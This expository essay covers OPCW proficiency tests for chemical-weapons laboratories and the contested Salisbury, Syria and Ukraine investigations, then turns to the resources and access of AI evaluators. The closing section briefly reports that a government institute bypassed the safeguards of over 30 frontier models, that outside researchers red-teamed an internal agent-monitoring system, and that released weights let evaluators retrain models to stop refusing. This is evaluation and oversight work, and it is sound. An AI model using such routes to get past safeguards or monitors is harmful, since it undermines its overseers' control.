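The OPCW normally runs two environmental tests a year, and designated laboratories volunteer to help. For the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a laboratory of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development prepared the samples and a Spanish laboratory helped to evaluate the results. Twenty-five governments nominated 32 laboratories, including those two. Of the other 30, 25 took the test for a grade and five took it as an ungraded trial.

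The preparing laboratory adds known chemicals to an ordinary material and makes sure they will still be there when the samples reach the participating laboratories. This work is slow; Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, for example, spent months on quality checks when it prepared the 56th test, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. In its call for nominations for the 58th test, the OPCW (2025) asked participants to arrange customs clearance for the samples in advance.

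Each participant receives six samples in two sets of three. In a soil set, for example, one sample contains the chemicals to be found, another is similar soil with nothing added, and the third contains control chemicals. A suspicious substance that also appears in the untreated soil probably has an innocent source. If a laboratory cannot find the control chemicals, something has gone wrong with its own work.

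The organisers try to make the task realistic. In the 48th test, in October 2020, the samples were hand sanitiser and body oil from two imaginary poisoning victims. Both products contained high concentrations of ordinary ingredients, some of which behaved much like the traces the analysts were looking for. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory and OPCW designated laboratory, identified all six target chemicals, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

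Participants have 15 days from receiving the samples to send their report. They must identify the relevant chemicals but don't have to measure how much of each is present, unlike in the IAEA's work on declared uranium, where the purpose is to measure the amount. A database match is not enough, and Bekiroğlu Ataş describes laboratories combining several methods to make an identification reliable. One method might break the molecule into fragments, while a gentler one leaves more of it whole and so reveals its total mass.

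None of the seven chemicals in the 58th test was a nerve agent or a blister agent. One was thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas reacts with water. Investigators often have to look for such products because the agent itself may have broken down before they arrive. Another, triethanolamine, is on the Convention's lists but is also common in cosmetics, so finding it would not by itself prove that anyone had made a weapon.

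The organisers planned to send the samples on 24 October. Participants discussed the preliminary results with OPCW staff on 10 February and had two weeks to comment. The OPCW (2026) published the final grades on 19 March.

| Grade | What earns it | Laboratories in the 58th test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Identifying every added chemical with sufficient data | 14 |
| B | Identifying all but one | 8 |
| C | Missing two or more but identifying over half | 3 |
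| D | Identifying less than half | 2 |
| F | Reporting a chemical that is not there or not relevant, or sending the report late or not at all | 0 |

Two of the 14 A's went to the assisting laboratories, which get an A if they do their part well. Ten of the 13 laboratories that got less than an A were not yet designated.

The graded participants lost far more credit for poor documentation than for failing to find the chemicals. In 23 of the 28 identifications for which they lost credit, the laboratory had named the right chemical but had not supplied enough data to support it. A Hungarian army laboratory named all seven chemicals correctly but got a D because it did not supply enough data for any of them. This grading is harsh but sensible, since an accused government will ask how the analysts know, and a correct answer without evidence would not persuade anyone.

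The scoring rules penalize a false positive even more heavily. In the tenth biomedical test, a Moroccan police laboratory reported two chemicals that were not present, missed all four that were, and received an F. A single false positive would have earned the same grade even if the laboratory had found all four. The rule is strict because a false positive in a real case could lead governments to punish a country for an attack that never took place. But it may also lead a cautious laboratory to leave a faint but genuine signal out of its report.

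Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and what it has done in response before taking the next test. The Moroccan laboratory took the 58th environmental test on a trial basis and identified all seven chemicals.

### Passing and failing records

To be designated, a laboratory needs accreditation for this kind of analysis from a recognised body. It must also have taken at least three of the last five tests, and its three latest grades must be all A's or two A's and a B. Once designated, it normally has to take a test every calendar year. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists the grades of every designated laboratory.

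Porton Down got a B in 2023 and As in 2024 and 2025, so it passes, but it would have failed with a second B in 2025.

The Indian Institute of Chemical Technology fails because its grades in the three latest tests were C, C and B. If it gets an A in the next test, its last three grades will be C, B and A, which is still a failure. A second A would make them B, A and A, which is a pass, so the earliest it could recover is the 60th test. Participants are scheduled to discuss the preliminary results of that test in February 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

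A laboratory takes longer to recover from a single C if the C is its latest grade. A Polish military laboratory got a C in the 57th test after two A's. It will fail until three more graded tests have moved the C out of its record. It took the 58th test on a trial basis and identified all seven chemicals, but received no grade.

When a designated laboratory fails, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. Four of the 29 environmental laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. The published grades show four failures, by the Indian institute, the Polish laboratory, a Japanese army school and a Romanian defence centre.

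Bekiroğlu Ataş sums up the standard as missing no more than one chemical in three consecutive tests. With seven chemicals in each test, that is one miss in 21. If a laboratory has a 95% chance of identifying and documenting each chemical, and its errors are independent, its chance of passing is

0.95²¹ + 21 × 0.05 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.72

A laboratory with 95% accuracy for each chemical would have a more than 25% chance of failing. At 99% accuracy, that chance would fall to 2%.

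The tests may nonetheless overstate how well the laboratories usually perform. Participants know months ahead when the samples will arrive and can assign their best people, but a real sample may arrive when the senior chemist is on leave. The IAEA's unannounced test samples give a better idea of everyday performance.

A laboratory also gets an A for assisting the OPCW with a test. Porton Down's A in 2024 was for preparing samples, and three of the 11 consecutive A's that Livermore had earned by 2020 were for evaluating other laboratories' reports. Both jobs take skill, but neither shows that a laboratory can identify an unknown chemical within 15 days.

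The system works surprisingly well across political divisions. A Chinese military academy evaluated the 48th test, in which Livermore got one of its A's, and Livermore was due to help evaluate the 60th. For the eleventh biomedical test, in 2026, Porton Down was to prepare the samples and the Chinese academy was to evaluate the results. An evaluator would struggle to mark a rival down unfairly, because the laboratory that prepares the samples fixes the right answers in advance and the rival can object to its grade. An AI verifier could test outside evaluators with planted answers in the same way.

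### The missing continent

In July 2019, the environmental network had 22 laboratories in 18 states, with four under suspension (OPCW 2019). By March 2026, it had grown to 29 laboratories in 24 states. Fourteen are in Europe, including two in Russia, and eleven are in Asia, including one in Türkiye. The United States has two, and Brazil and Australia have one each. Africa has none, and the Brazilian laboratory is the only one in Latin America.

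The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) lists 18 laboratories in 14 states as of August 2024, one of them suspended. Testing blood and urine requires more sensitive instruments and staff who know how to handle the samples. In the 2025 biomedical test, 24 laboratories got an A, all in Europe, Asia, Australia or the United States.

Some African laboratories are getting close to an A. In the 58th environmental test, a Nigerian and a South African laboratory each missed it by one chemical because of insufficient data. A Tanzanian laboratory that took the test as a trial named six of the seven chemicals but did not document any of them well enough to score.

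The OPCW helps laboratories with this kind of weakness. It has an easier entry test, and it pairs new laboratories with experienced ones so staff can train at each other's workplaces. The OPCW's *Call for Applications for an Online Proficiency Testing Course* (2026) describes a free-standing module on how to write the reports. The course had 40 places for chemists from all member states.

Money is harder to provide. At Livermore, about 20 scientists work long days for two weeks on each test. That is roughly 200 working days, most of a year for one person, not counting instruments or preparation. A laboratory also has to pay its staff and keep its accreditation in years when no real sample arrives. Few governments would pay for this only to help the OPCW.

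### Laboratories run by defence ministries

Armed forces have their own reasons to pay for these laboratories, since they need to know whether their gas masks and detectors work. More than 20 of the 29 environmental laboratories belong to armed forces, defence ministries or defence research agencies. Exceptions include Finland's laboratory, which is part of a university, and Turkey's, which belongs to the health ministry.

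Some of these institutions have themselves worked on chemical weapons. Porton Down worked on Britain's until the 1950s, and one of the two designated Russian laboratories belongs to the institute where Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents. Their staff know a great deal about these chemicals, but their governments may have a stake in the result.

The OPCW handles this risk much as the IAEA does, by sending coded samples to more than one laboratory. It also keeps the choice of laboratories secret, which makes it harder for a government to pressure the analysts. But outsiders then cannot check whether the laboratories in a disputed case came from countries with no stake in it.

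The OPCW has an advantage over the IAEA because it does not have to rely on a recognised class of weapon-owning states for expertise. A country can build a good laboratory through permitted work on protection against chemical weapons, as Finland, Singapore and Switzerland have done. This is better evidence than anything in the nuclear record that a country can develop such expertise without having the weapons, although many of the laboratories handle small amounts of chemical agents.

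### Chemicals outside the database

Bekiroğlu Ataş notes that one or two of the chemicals in a test are often missing from the databases. No database could contain them all, because a single entry on the Convention's lists can cover a family of thousands of possible molecules. When a chemical has no match, the analyst has to work out its structure from the masses of the whole molecule and its fragments, and ideally compare it with a reference sample of the same chemical. This can take up much of the 15 days.

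Including unlisted chemicals in the tests is a good idea because a state trying to evade inspectors would have good reason to choose one. Members did not agree to add Novichok agents to the Convention's lists until 2019, decades after Soviet chemists made them. By 2025, Novichok agents were in a graded test, and 22 of the 24 graded participants, not counting the assisting laboratories, correctly identified all four chemicals.

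Biological toxins are a harder problem. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is on the same list as the nerve agents, but it is a large protein that a gas chromatograph cannot vaporise intact. Laboratories therefore need different methods. The OPCW began organising exercises on toxins in 2016 and had held seven exercises and one trial test by 2024. It finished a second trial, on ricin, in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026), but after ten years of preparation it had not yet introduced an official graded test for toxins.

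### Seven years and out

The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, as the IAEA does. Under a 2003 decision by its members, an average of one-seventh of the staff subject to the limit should leave each year. If everyone stayed for exactly seven years, the staff at any given time would have been there for three and a half years on average.

Members defend the tenure limit by calling the OPCW a "non-career organisation". They also want it to recruit from as many countries as possible, and with only a few hundred posts for 193 members, staff have to leave to make room for others. New chemists bring recent laboratory skills, and those who leave can take what they have learned to their own country's laboratory or inspectorate. The limit also prevents one official from controlling the tests for decades.

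The limit on how long staff can serve means that the OPCW loses experienced people. In a 2023 decision, the members of the OPCW (2023) acknowledged that this might make it harder for the organisation to do its job, and they let the Director-General keep up to ten people at a time for as many as three extra years. In March 2025, the Executive Council of the OPCW (2025) also allowed former staff to return for a second term of seven years, normally after at least three years away. Returning staff can hold no more than 20 posts at a time, and each person can return only once. The council will review the arrangement in 2027.

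These exceptions are modest but useful, because some experience will soon be impossible to replace. The United States destroyed the last of the large declared stockpiles in July 2023. An inspector who joined that month will reach the limit in 2030. After that, unless another large stockpile turns up, only people covered by the exceptions will have verified the destruction of one first-hand.

In the OPCW laboratory, the database and written procedures preserve some of what departing staff knew. Much of the rest is held by chemists at the national laboratories, where the OPCW's seven-year limit on service doesn't apply. Armando Alcaraz, for example, had led Livermore's work for the OPCW for about 20 years by the time of the 48th test. Someone at the OPCW laboratory who is subject to the limit would probably organise fewer than 14 environmental tests before leaving, so the OPCW's examiners often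 have less experience of its tests than the chemists they examine.

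## Chemical samples in disputed investigations

The organisers of a graded test know what they put in the samples, but in a real dispute only the guilty side knows. That side may be a government that can use diplomats, news channels and spies against an unwelcome result. The OPCW's designated laboratories faced two such disputes in the spring of 2018, over a poisoning in England and an attack in Syria, and Russia contested the conclusions both times.

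### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. A policeman, Nicholas Bailey, also fell ill. Porton Down, a British government laboratory, identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, and the British government blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Because the laboratory belonged to the accuser, its finding was unlikely to convince a government that did not already trust Britain.

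Britain asked the OPCW to check. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), a team did its main work from 21 to 23 March. It drew blood from the three patients after checking their photo identification, and collected environmental samples at places that might still be contaminated. It also asked for and received portions of the samples that the British authorities had already taken, so that it could verify the British analysis.

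The British portions could show whether Porton Down had analysed its samples correctly, but not whether somebody had added the poison before dividing them. The team's own samples addressed that second suspicion. The blood samples were the stronger evidence, because somebody might have contaminated a doorstep before the team arrived but could hardly have tampered with blood that the team drew itself and kept under seal.

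The OPCW's laboratory received the samples and distributed them to designated laboratories. Two analysed the blood and another two the environmental samples, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). On 12 April the OPCW announced that the results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. It did not name the chemical publicly, but every member state, including Russia, could read the name and structure in a classified report.

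The OPCW did not determine who made the poison, where they made it, or who used it. Its team noted that the poison was very pure. That is consistent with production in a well-equipped laboratory, but it removed a possible clue, because impurities can indicate how a chemical was made.

That summer Charles Rowley and Dawn Sturgess fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess died. The OPCW (2018) reported that designated laboratories found the same nerve agent in a sample that was 97% to 98% pure. The laboratories identified the impurities but could not tell whether both poisonings involved the same batch, because the Salisbury samples had been exposed to the weather and nobody knew how the Amesbury bottle had been stored.

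By the time the OPCW announced its results, more than 20 countries had expelled over 100 Russian diplomats, relying on Britain's statements and intelligence. Better chemical analysis would not have changed that decision or made Russia admit responsibility. The OPCW's analysis did narrow the dispute, because a government that doubted Porton Down's results now also had to explain those of four other laboratories.

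### The control sample

Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia had obtained confidential findings from the designated laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, and that they showed a chemical called BZ and its precursor in the samples, PBS reported. BZ incapacitates people but does not normally kill them. Lavrov argued that the United States, Britain and other NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals, whereas neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever developed it. If he was right, the OPCW had left evidence that suggested a Western source out of its public summary.

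The OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered on 18 April, telling member states that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared a control sample containing a BZ precursor, and that it had "nothing to do with" the samples from Salisbury, according to RFE/RL. The Russian Foreign Ministry remained sceptical, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog’s Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018).

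The OPCW uses control samples in real cases as well as in its graded tests, and sends them with the real samples under a code. The analysts have to report whatever they find in every container, so anyone who reads the report without the key to the codes could honestly mistake the control for evidence.

It is hard to know whether Lavrov's mistake was honest. The day before his announcement, four Russian intelligence agents were caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next to its headquarters. This detail comes from *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) on Al-Bab, the website of the journalist Brian Whitaker, a critic of Russia's claims about chemical weapons.

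A neutral government did not have to rely entirely on Üzümcü's word, because two laboratories had found evidence of the nerve agent in the victims' blood. BZ in another container could not explain that finding. Even if Lavrov's claim had been true, it would have shown at most that a second poison was involved.

The OPCW's position would have been weaker if it had improvised the control or kept poor records of it. A verifier that plants controls with known answers, whether in soil samples or in an AI evaluation, should first give a third party a sealed record of them so that it can prove what it planted if the results leak.

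### Comparing sarin with Syria's stockpile

Salisbury involved a government that wanted the OPCW to come. In Syria, the government under suspicion controlled access to most of the evidence.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared a stockpile, which other countries removed and destroyed, but chemical attacks continued. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether an attack had happened, but not who was responsible. A joint body with the UN could assign blame until Russia vetoed its renewal, as Al-Bab (2020) recounts. In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave that task to the organisation's own staff, who formed the Investigation and Identification Team.

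The team's first report (OPCW, 2020) attributed three attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, an opposition-held town, to the Syrian air force. The team is not a court and needs only "reasonable grounds" to believe something, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

Two of the attacks involved sarin, and the OPCW could compare the traces with samples it had from Syria's declared stockpile. Sarin contains small amounts of leftover ingredients, contaminants and by-products, and the mixture depends on how the sarin was made. An OPCW working paper on chemical forensics (2025) describes how analysts can match two samples of a weapon with each other, or match a weapon with an ingredient that may have gone into it.

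The investigators used both. Three designated laboratories analysed five samples of a main ingredient from the Syrian stockpile. One laboratory then made sarin from two of those samples, and from its own supply of the same ingredient for comparison. The chemicals in these experiments strongly resembled those found at Ltamenah. They also resembled the traces from Khan Shaykhun, another Syrian town, attacked with sarin five days after the last of the three Ltamenah attacks. The OPCW needed a laboratory with the skill and the legal right to make a little sarin for this work, but it did not have to own a weapon.

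A match can be strong evidence about the recipe and still say nothing about who used the sarin. Suppose sarin made by Syria's method leaves these traces nine times in ten, and sarin made by any other method does so once in a hundred. (The numbers are invented.) Finding the traces then multiplies the odds in favour of Syria's method by

0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90.

But the traces are equally likely whether the air force dropped the sarin or rebels had stolen it from the government, so they don't change the odds between those two explanations.

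The team therefore looked for other evidence to rule out theft or staging. Specialists judged that the metal fragments very likely came from a type of bomb that only Syria had built. Two of the bomb's filling plugs were still closed and difficult to open, yet had traces of sarin inside, which a hoaxer would have struggled to put there. Flight records showed a Syrian military jet over the area at the right time. Syria had also repeatedly insisted that its stockpile was always under its full control, which made theft, the best alternative explanation, less plausible.

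The team considered whether rebels might have taken contaminated fragments from an old test range, but learned that Syria had tested this type of bomb there with mustard agent, not sarin. Rebels staging a hoax would also have gone to great effort and then barely publicised the first attack.

The weakest part of the case was the handling of the samples before the OPCW received them. Syria refused the team access, so the team relied on samples others had collected. One soil sample, taken from the crater on 26 March 2017, did not reach the OPCW until 12 August. The investigators reconstructed its history from videos whose locations they had checked and interviews with the people who had handled it. They set aside a large metal fragment partly because they could not confirm where it had been. This reconstruction was careful, but it is less reliable than having an inspector seal the sample at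 the crater.

Outside chemists also cannot check the comparison in full, because the detailed chemistry is in a classified annex open only to member states. Publishing it might help someone make sarin. If an AI verifier based an accusation on a developer's secret data, outside experts would be similarly unable to check it in full.

The third attack involved chlorine, which is much harder to trace because water companies and factories use it widely. Soil near the cylinder that hit Ltamenah's hospital contained more chloride than soil 50 or 150 metres away, which fits a leak from the cylinder. But the team acknowledged that no single chemical proves that somebody released chlorine gas, or shows whose gas it was. A medical expert could not draw a confident conclusion from the patients' records. The team had to rely on witnesses, flight information, and physical evidence such as the hole in the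 hospital's roof. A forensic institute estimated that the hole was at least 50 centimetres wide, large enough for the cylinder, which was about 38 centimetres wide.

EA WorldView reported that the Syrian government called the findings fabricated and the team illegitimate, and that Russia echoed the complaint. Laboratory analysis cannot settle the charge of illegitimacy, because it concerns what the OPCW's members had the right to authorise.

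In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council responded to the report by giving Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights in the organisation. A closer chemical match would probably have added little to these measures, because Syria's refusal did not depend on the strength of the evidence and Russia could still veto any punishment by the Security Council.

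### Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed Syria for a chemical attack and bombed Syrian targets a week later. The Fact-Finding Mission arrived in Syria in the middle of the month, so no laboratory result from its samples could have influenced the decision to bomb. Russia also reached its conclusion before the mission arrived, saying three days after the incident that its own specialists had found no traces of chlorine or sarin in Douma.

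The OPCW's samples had a better chain of custody than those from Ltamenah. According to Al-Bab (2018), there were 86 environmental samples and 43 biomedical ones. OPCW investigators collected all but five of the environmental samples themselves and sealed them in front of Syrian officials. The OPCW's laboratory later divided them for analysis. An interim report that July described chlorinated chemicals in the samples but no sign of nerve agents.

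In its final report, on 1 March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It said the chemical contained reactive chlorine and was probably chlorine gas. It did not say who was responsible.

Two former inspectors objected. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene, one on a bed beneath a damaged roof and the other on a balcony beside a hole. He thought they were more likely to have been placed there by hand than to have fallen from an aircraft. His assessment appeared on a campaign group's website in May 2019. The other, the chemist Brendan Whelan, had written most of the first draft of the interim report. In late 2019 WikiLeaks published a series of internal documents. Four of the first six concerned the preparation of that report, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*.

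Their supporters often treat these separate disputes as one scandal. Only a small part of the disagreement concerns what the laboratories measured.

Whelan (2026) objects that certain chlorinated compounds were present only at levels one would expect in the natural environment, and that the OPCW removed this fact from its report, but does not accuse the laboratories of inventing chemicals. The objection is serious because wood and soil can contain such compounds without any attack, so the amount matters as well as the identity. Yet the OPCW's graded tests do not require laboratories to measure amounts. The natural way to settle the matter would be to compare the samples with similar materials from nearby buildings that had not been attacked, much as the investigators at Ltamenah compared soil at different distances.

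Whelan also writes that in June 2018 he and colleagues consulted German toxicologists, who ruled out chlorine as the cause of death of more than 40 victims. The final report did not mention their opinion. ScheerPost (2026), in an article sympathetic to Whelan, reported that the OPCW had since admitted withholding the opinion and the fact that it had consulted the toxicologists.

Some of the inspectors' supporters had relied on a weaker argument, that blood and other biological samples from the alleged victims contained no relevant chemicals. As Al-Bab (2019) pointed out, nobody had expected those samples to reveal chlorine, so a negative result is not evidence against its use. The toxicologists' objection, however, concerns how the victims died. The mission may have had good reasons for giving it less weight, but leaving it out was a mistake. The OPCW could have summarised the experts' opinion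 without naming them and explained why it reached a different conclusion.

According to SABC News, the OPCW's next head, Fernando Arias, said the mission had left out Henderson's assessment of how the cylinders got there because it pointed to who was responsible, which was outside the mission's remit. This is not a very good reason. If somebody had placed the cylinders by hand, that would cast doubt on whether the attack had happened at all, which the mission did have to determine. The mission had itself consulted three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy.

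The OPCW argued more convincingly that Henderson had seen only part of the evidence. He had stopped helping the mission seven months before its final report, and did not have the experts' assessments, the laboratory results or the witness interviews. Henderson maintained that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred. In his statement, summarised in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), he rejected the label of whistleblower, praised the OPCW's staff, and said he wanted science and engineering to resolve the matter.

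The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson and Whelan Inspectors A and B. Outside investigators, working under Arias's deputy, interviewed 29 people. They found that Henderson had given university professors a memory stick containing highly classified material and misled the professors into thinking that the OPCW had officially engaged them, and that Whelan had discussed secret information with staff who had no need to know it. They could not establish that either man had sent the engineering study to the website, and both men had refused to cooperate.

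The investigators also played down the inspectors' roles. They wrote that Whelan never left the command post in Damascus, because he lacked the training to deploy in the field, and that he had agreed in writing to the interim report. He left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission had done most of its analysis. Whelan says he planned the investigation's scientific work and was the main author of its report. These accounts are largely compatible, since someone can plan the sampling and write a draft from an office. The inquiry was about secrecy and did not test whether Henderson's engineering or Whelan's toxicology was right.

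Whelan challenged his punishment before the International Labour Organisation's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international bodies. It ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction and awarded him 20,000 euros; he had originally asked for 350,000. Whelan says the case also exposed an internal message relaying to staff the director-general's instructions "to not engage with this person". He argues that a few people in key positions served outside powers, and complains that an official who controlled access to Arias had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria.

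The ruling supports Whelan's complaint that the OPCW treated him unfairly, but the judges considered only the disciplinary procedure, so it does not support the claim that rebels staged the attack. Whelan writes that he did not intend his 2019 letter to Arias to challenge whether a chemical attack had happened, although he thinks the missing evidence would have reversed the report's conclusions. According to Al-Bab, Whelan's original draft left open several explanations, including a chemical attack.

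Xavier's *OPCW Report Finds Syrian Regime Responsible For Deadly 2018 Chemical Weapons Attack* reports that in January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders on Douma. This finding is the strongest published answer to Henderson, because the team conducted a separate investigation with more time and a mandate to identify who was responsible. It is less convincing to people who distrust the OPCW's management, since the team works for the same organisation.

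More measurements of background levels could have settled part of Whelan's complaint. They would not have prevented the bombing or Russia's claim of a hoax, which both came earlier. The OPCW could have done more for its reputation by publishing the dissent in an annex alongside the conclusion. This would have embarrassed it briefly, but the dispute over the leaks was still causing it trouble in 2026.

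### Tear gas in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, each side has accused the other of using toxic chemicals. After a request from Ukraine, the OPCW announced in November 2024 that two designated laboratories had independently found CS, a type of tear gas, in a grenade shell and in soil from a trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region. In February 2025 it reported that CS had been found again, in further incidents in the same region. Police may use CS against rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a method of warfare.

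Ukraine had collected the trench samples itself. The OPCW's experts examined the records of who had held the samples, interviewed witnesses, and concluded that the chain of custody was intact. The OPCW did not say who had used the gas. That would have been hard to determine even from a perfect analysis, because many countries make CS and both armies were fighting over the same ground. Investigators would need evidence such as a grenade's markings, drone footage or captured orders to connect the grenade with an army.

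### Syria opens up

After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW dealt for the first time with a Syrian government that wanted its predecessor's crimes exposed. In January 2026 the attribution team published its fifth report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The OPCW (2026) described the investigation as the team's first with full access to the country. The team again found reasonable grounds to conclude that an air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder near a cave hospital, injuring 35 people whom the team could name and affecting dozens more.

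The chemistry was also more ambitious than in the Ltamenah hospital case. Investigators had been unable to obtain the Ltamenah cylinder, but the OPCW had held the one from Kafr Zeita since April 2017. Chemists examined the corrosion inside it, looked for a marker of exposure to reactive chlorine in paint, and studied changes in its brass valve. They also used the chemical data to assess whether somebody had staged the scene. Two designated laboratories and a forensic institute ran new analyses on 12 samples, and none of the outside experts had worked on the incident before. This work partly answers the complaint that chlorine leaves no usable evidence. But the findings came more than nine years after the attack, when Assad had already fled to Russia.

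Access helped even more in judging whether Syria's original declaration was complete. The OPCW had doubted that it was for years, partly because of its samples. At Barzah, a Syrian research site, inspectors had found a possible breakdown product of a chemical on the Convention's most tightly controlled list. Two years later Syria had still not explained it adequately, according to Al-Bab (2020). The sample suggested that something was missing from the declaration, but it didn't show how much was missing or where it was.

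By April 2026 the OPCW knew of more than 100 places that might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme, besides the 26 Syria had declared. Its teams had visited more than 20 of them and collected 19 samples, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The samples, together with interviews and documents, indicated that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of these sites. The new government had also handed over more than 50,000 pages of records. Even so, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had identified in Syria's declaration remained open, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The OPCW's staff had left the country in March because of security threats, so the government's cooperation did not guarantee access.

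In May the OPCW disclosed that it and the Syrian authorities had found a cache of undeclared chemical weapons (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) called this the first such effort since 2014. In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

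Even in Syria, where the OPCW had early grounds for suspicion and time to pursue them, a more sensitive instrument at Barzah could not have found bombs stored somewhere else. The IAEA has the same difficulty with the Iranian sites that its inspectors cannot enter.

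## The technical capacity of today's AI evaluators

Once the IAEA or the OPCW has a sample, its laboratories can analyse it without further help from the inspected government. AI evaluators can rarely take away anything comparable. They usually send questions and tasks to a model that runs on computers the developer owns or rents, and the developer can withdraw access. The main outside evaluators are government institutes and a few small research groups, such as METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own.

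### What evaluators can see

An evaluator can use the same interface as a paying customer to send a model thousands of questions and grade the answers. But developers add filters to their commercial models that block certain requests, in addition to the refusals trained into the model itself. A model that gives no answer to a question about a nerve agent may still be able to answer it. To measure what the model can do, the evaluator needs the developer to switch the filters off. In 2026, US government evaluators had versions of Anthropic and OpenAI models with the filters off.

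Evaluators have more influence if they get access before release, because they then have to persuade the company only to delay a launch rather than to withdraw a product.

Evaluators cannot learn from either arrangement whether the company keeps a stronger model for its own use, or how it supervises the models its staff use. To find out, they need internal records and interviews with employees. In 2026 two researchers from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research had three weeks of deep access to the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, as METR reported that October in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

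An evaluator with a copy of a model's weights can do the most. It can run the model on its own machines as often as it likes, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and hide the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, but several Chinese companies publish theirs.

### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to shared public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator, and it works closely with AI companies to test leading models before release. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models and found ways around the safeguards of all of them, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving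 fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

AISI needs the computing power because thorough tests use so much of it. An AI agent works through a task by producing text in small pieces called tokens, and the evaluator has to decide when to stop it. If an agent needs 80 million tokens to break into a network, a test that ends at 50 million will record a failure. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's warning in July 2026 that low-budget tests could therefore understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Chemists face a similar problem with insensitive instruments, but they can measure an instrument's detection limit, while AI evaluators can't be sure what a larger budget would have revealed.

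The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of the centre's parent institute was still filling in as director.

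The US centre also depends on cooperation. Leading companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models voluntarily, and the Trump administration has also chosen a voluntary system. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the government also uses a classified test of cyber abilities to define which models count as "covered" frontier models. Outsiders therefore can't check the threshold. In June a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

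Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in December 2025, with A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The institute is advisory and has no explicit mandate to verify anything. Anthropic has promised in a memorandum with the Australian government to carry out safety evaluations with it, alongside the British, American and Japanese institutes.

The Lowy Institute's September 2026 article *AI needs trust* presents Australia's lack of a frontier AI company as an advantage. A verifier from a country with such companies might be lenient towards them or use inspections to learn rivals' methods, and Australia would have little reason to do either. The article concedes that China would be unlikely to regard a close American ally as neutral. Australia's four-year funding is also less than half of what AISI spends in one year, so for now its institute would have to rely on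 larger ones for much of the work.

Unlike the others, the European Commission has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act also asks developers of models with "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). Free access spares a small evaluator the cost of using the model, which can be considerable when an agent runs for days, but it does not cover salaries.

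### The independent groups

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do some of the best independent work, but they are small and depend on whatever access they can negotiate, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution*. A 2026 opinion article in Fortune says that SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and leading cybersecurity and audit firms also have relevant skills.

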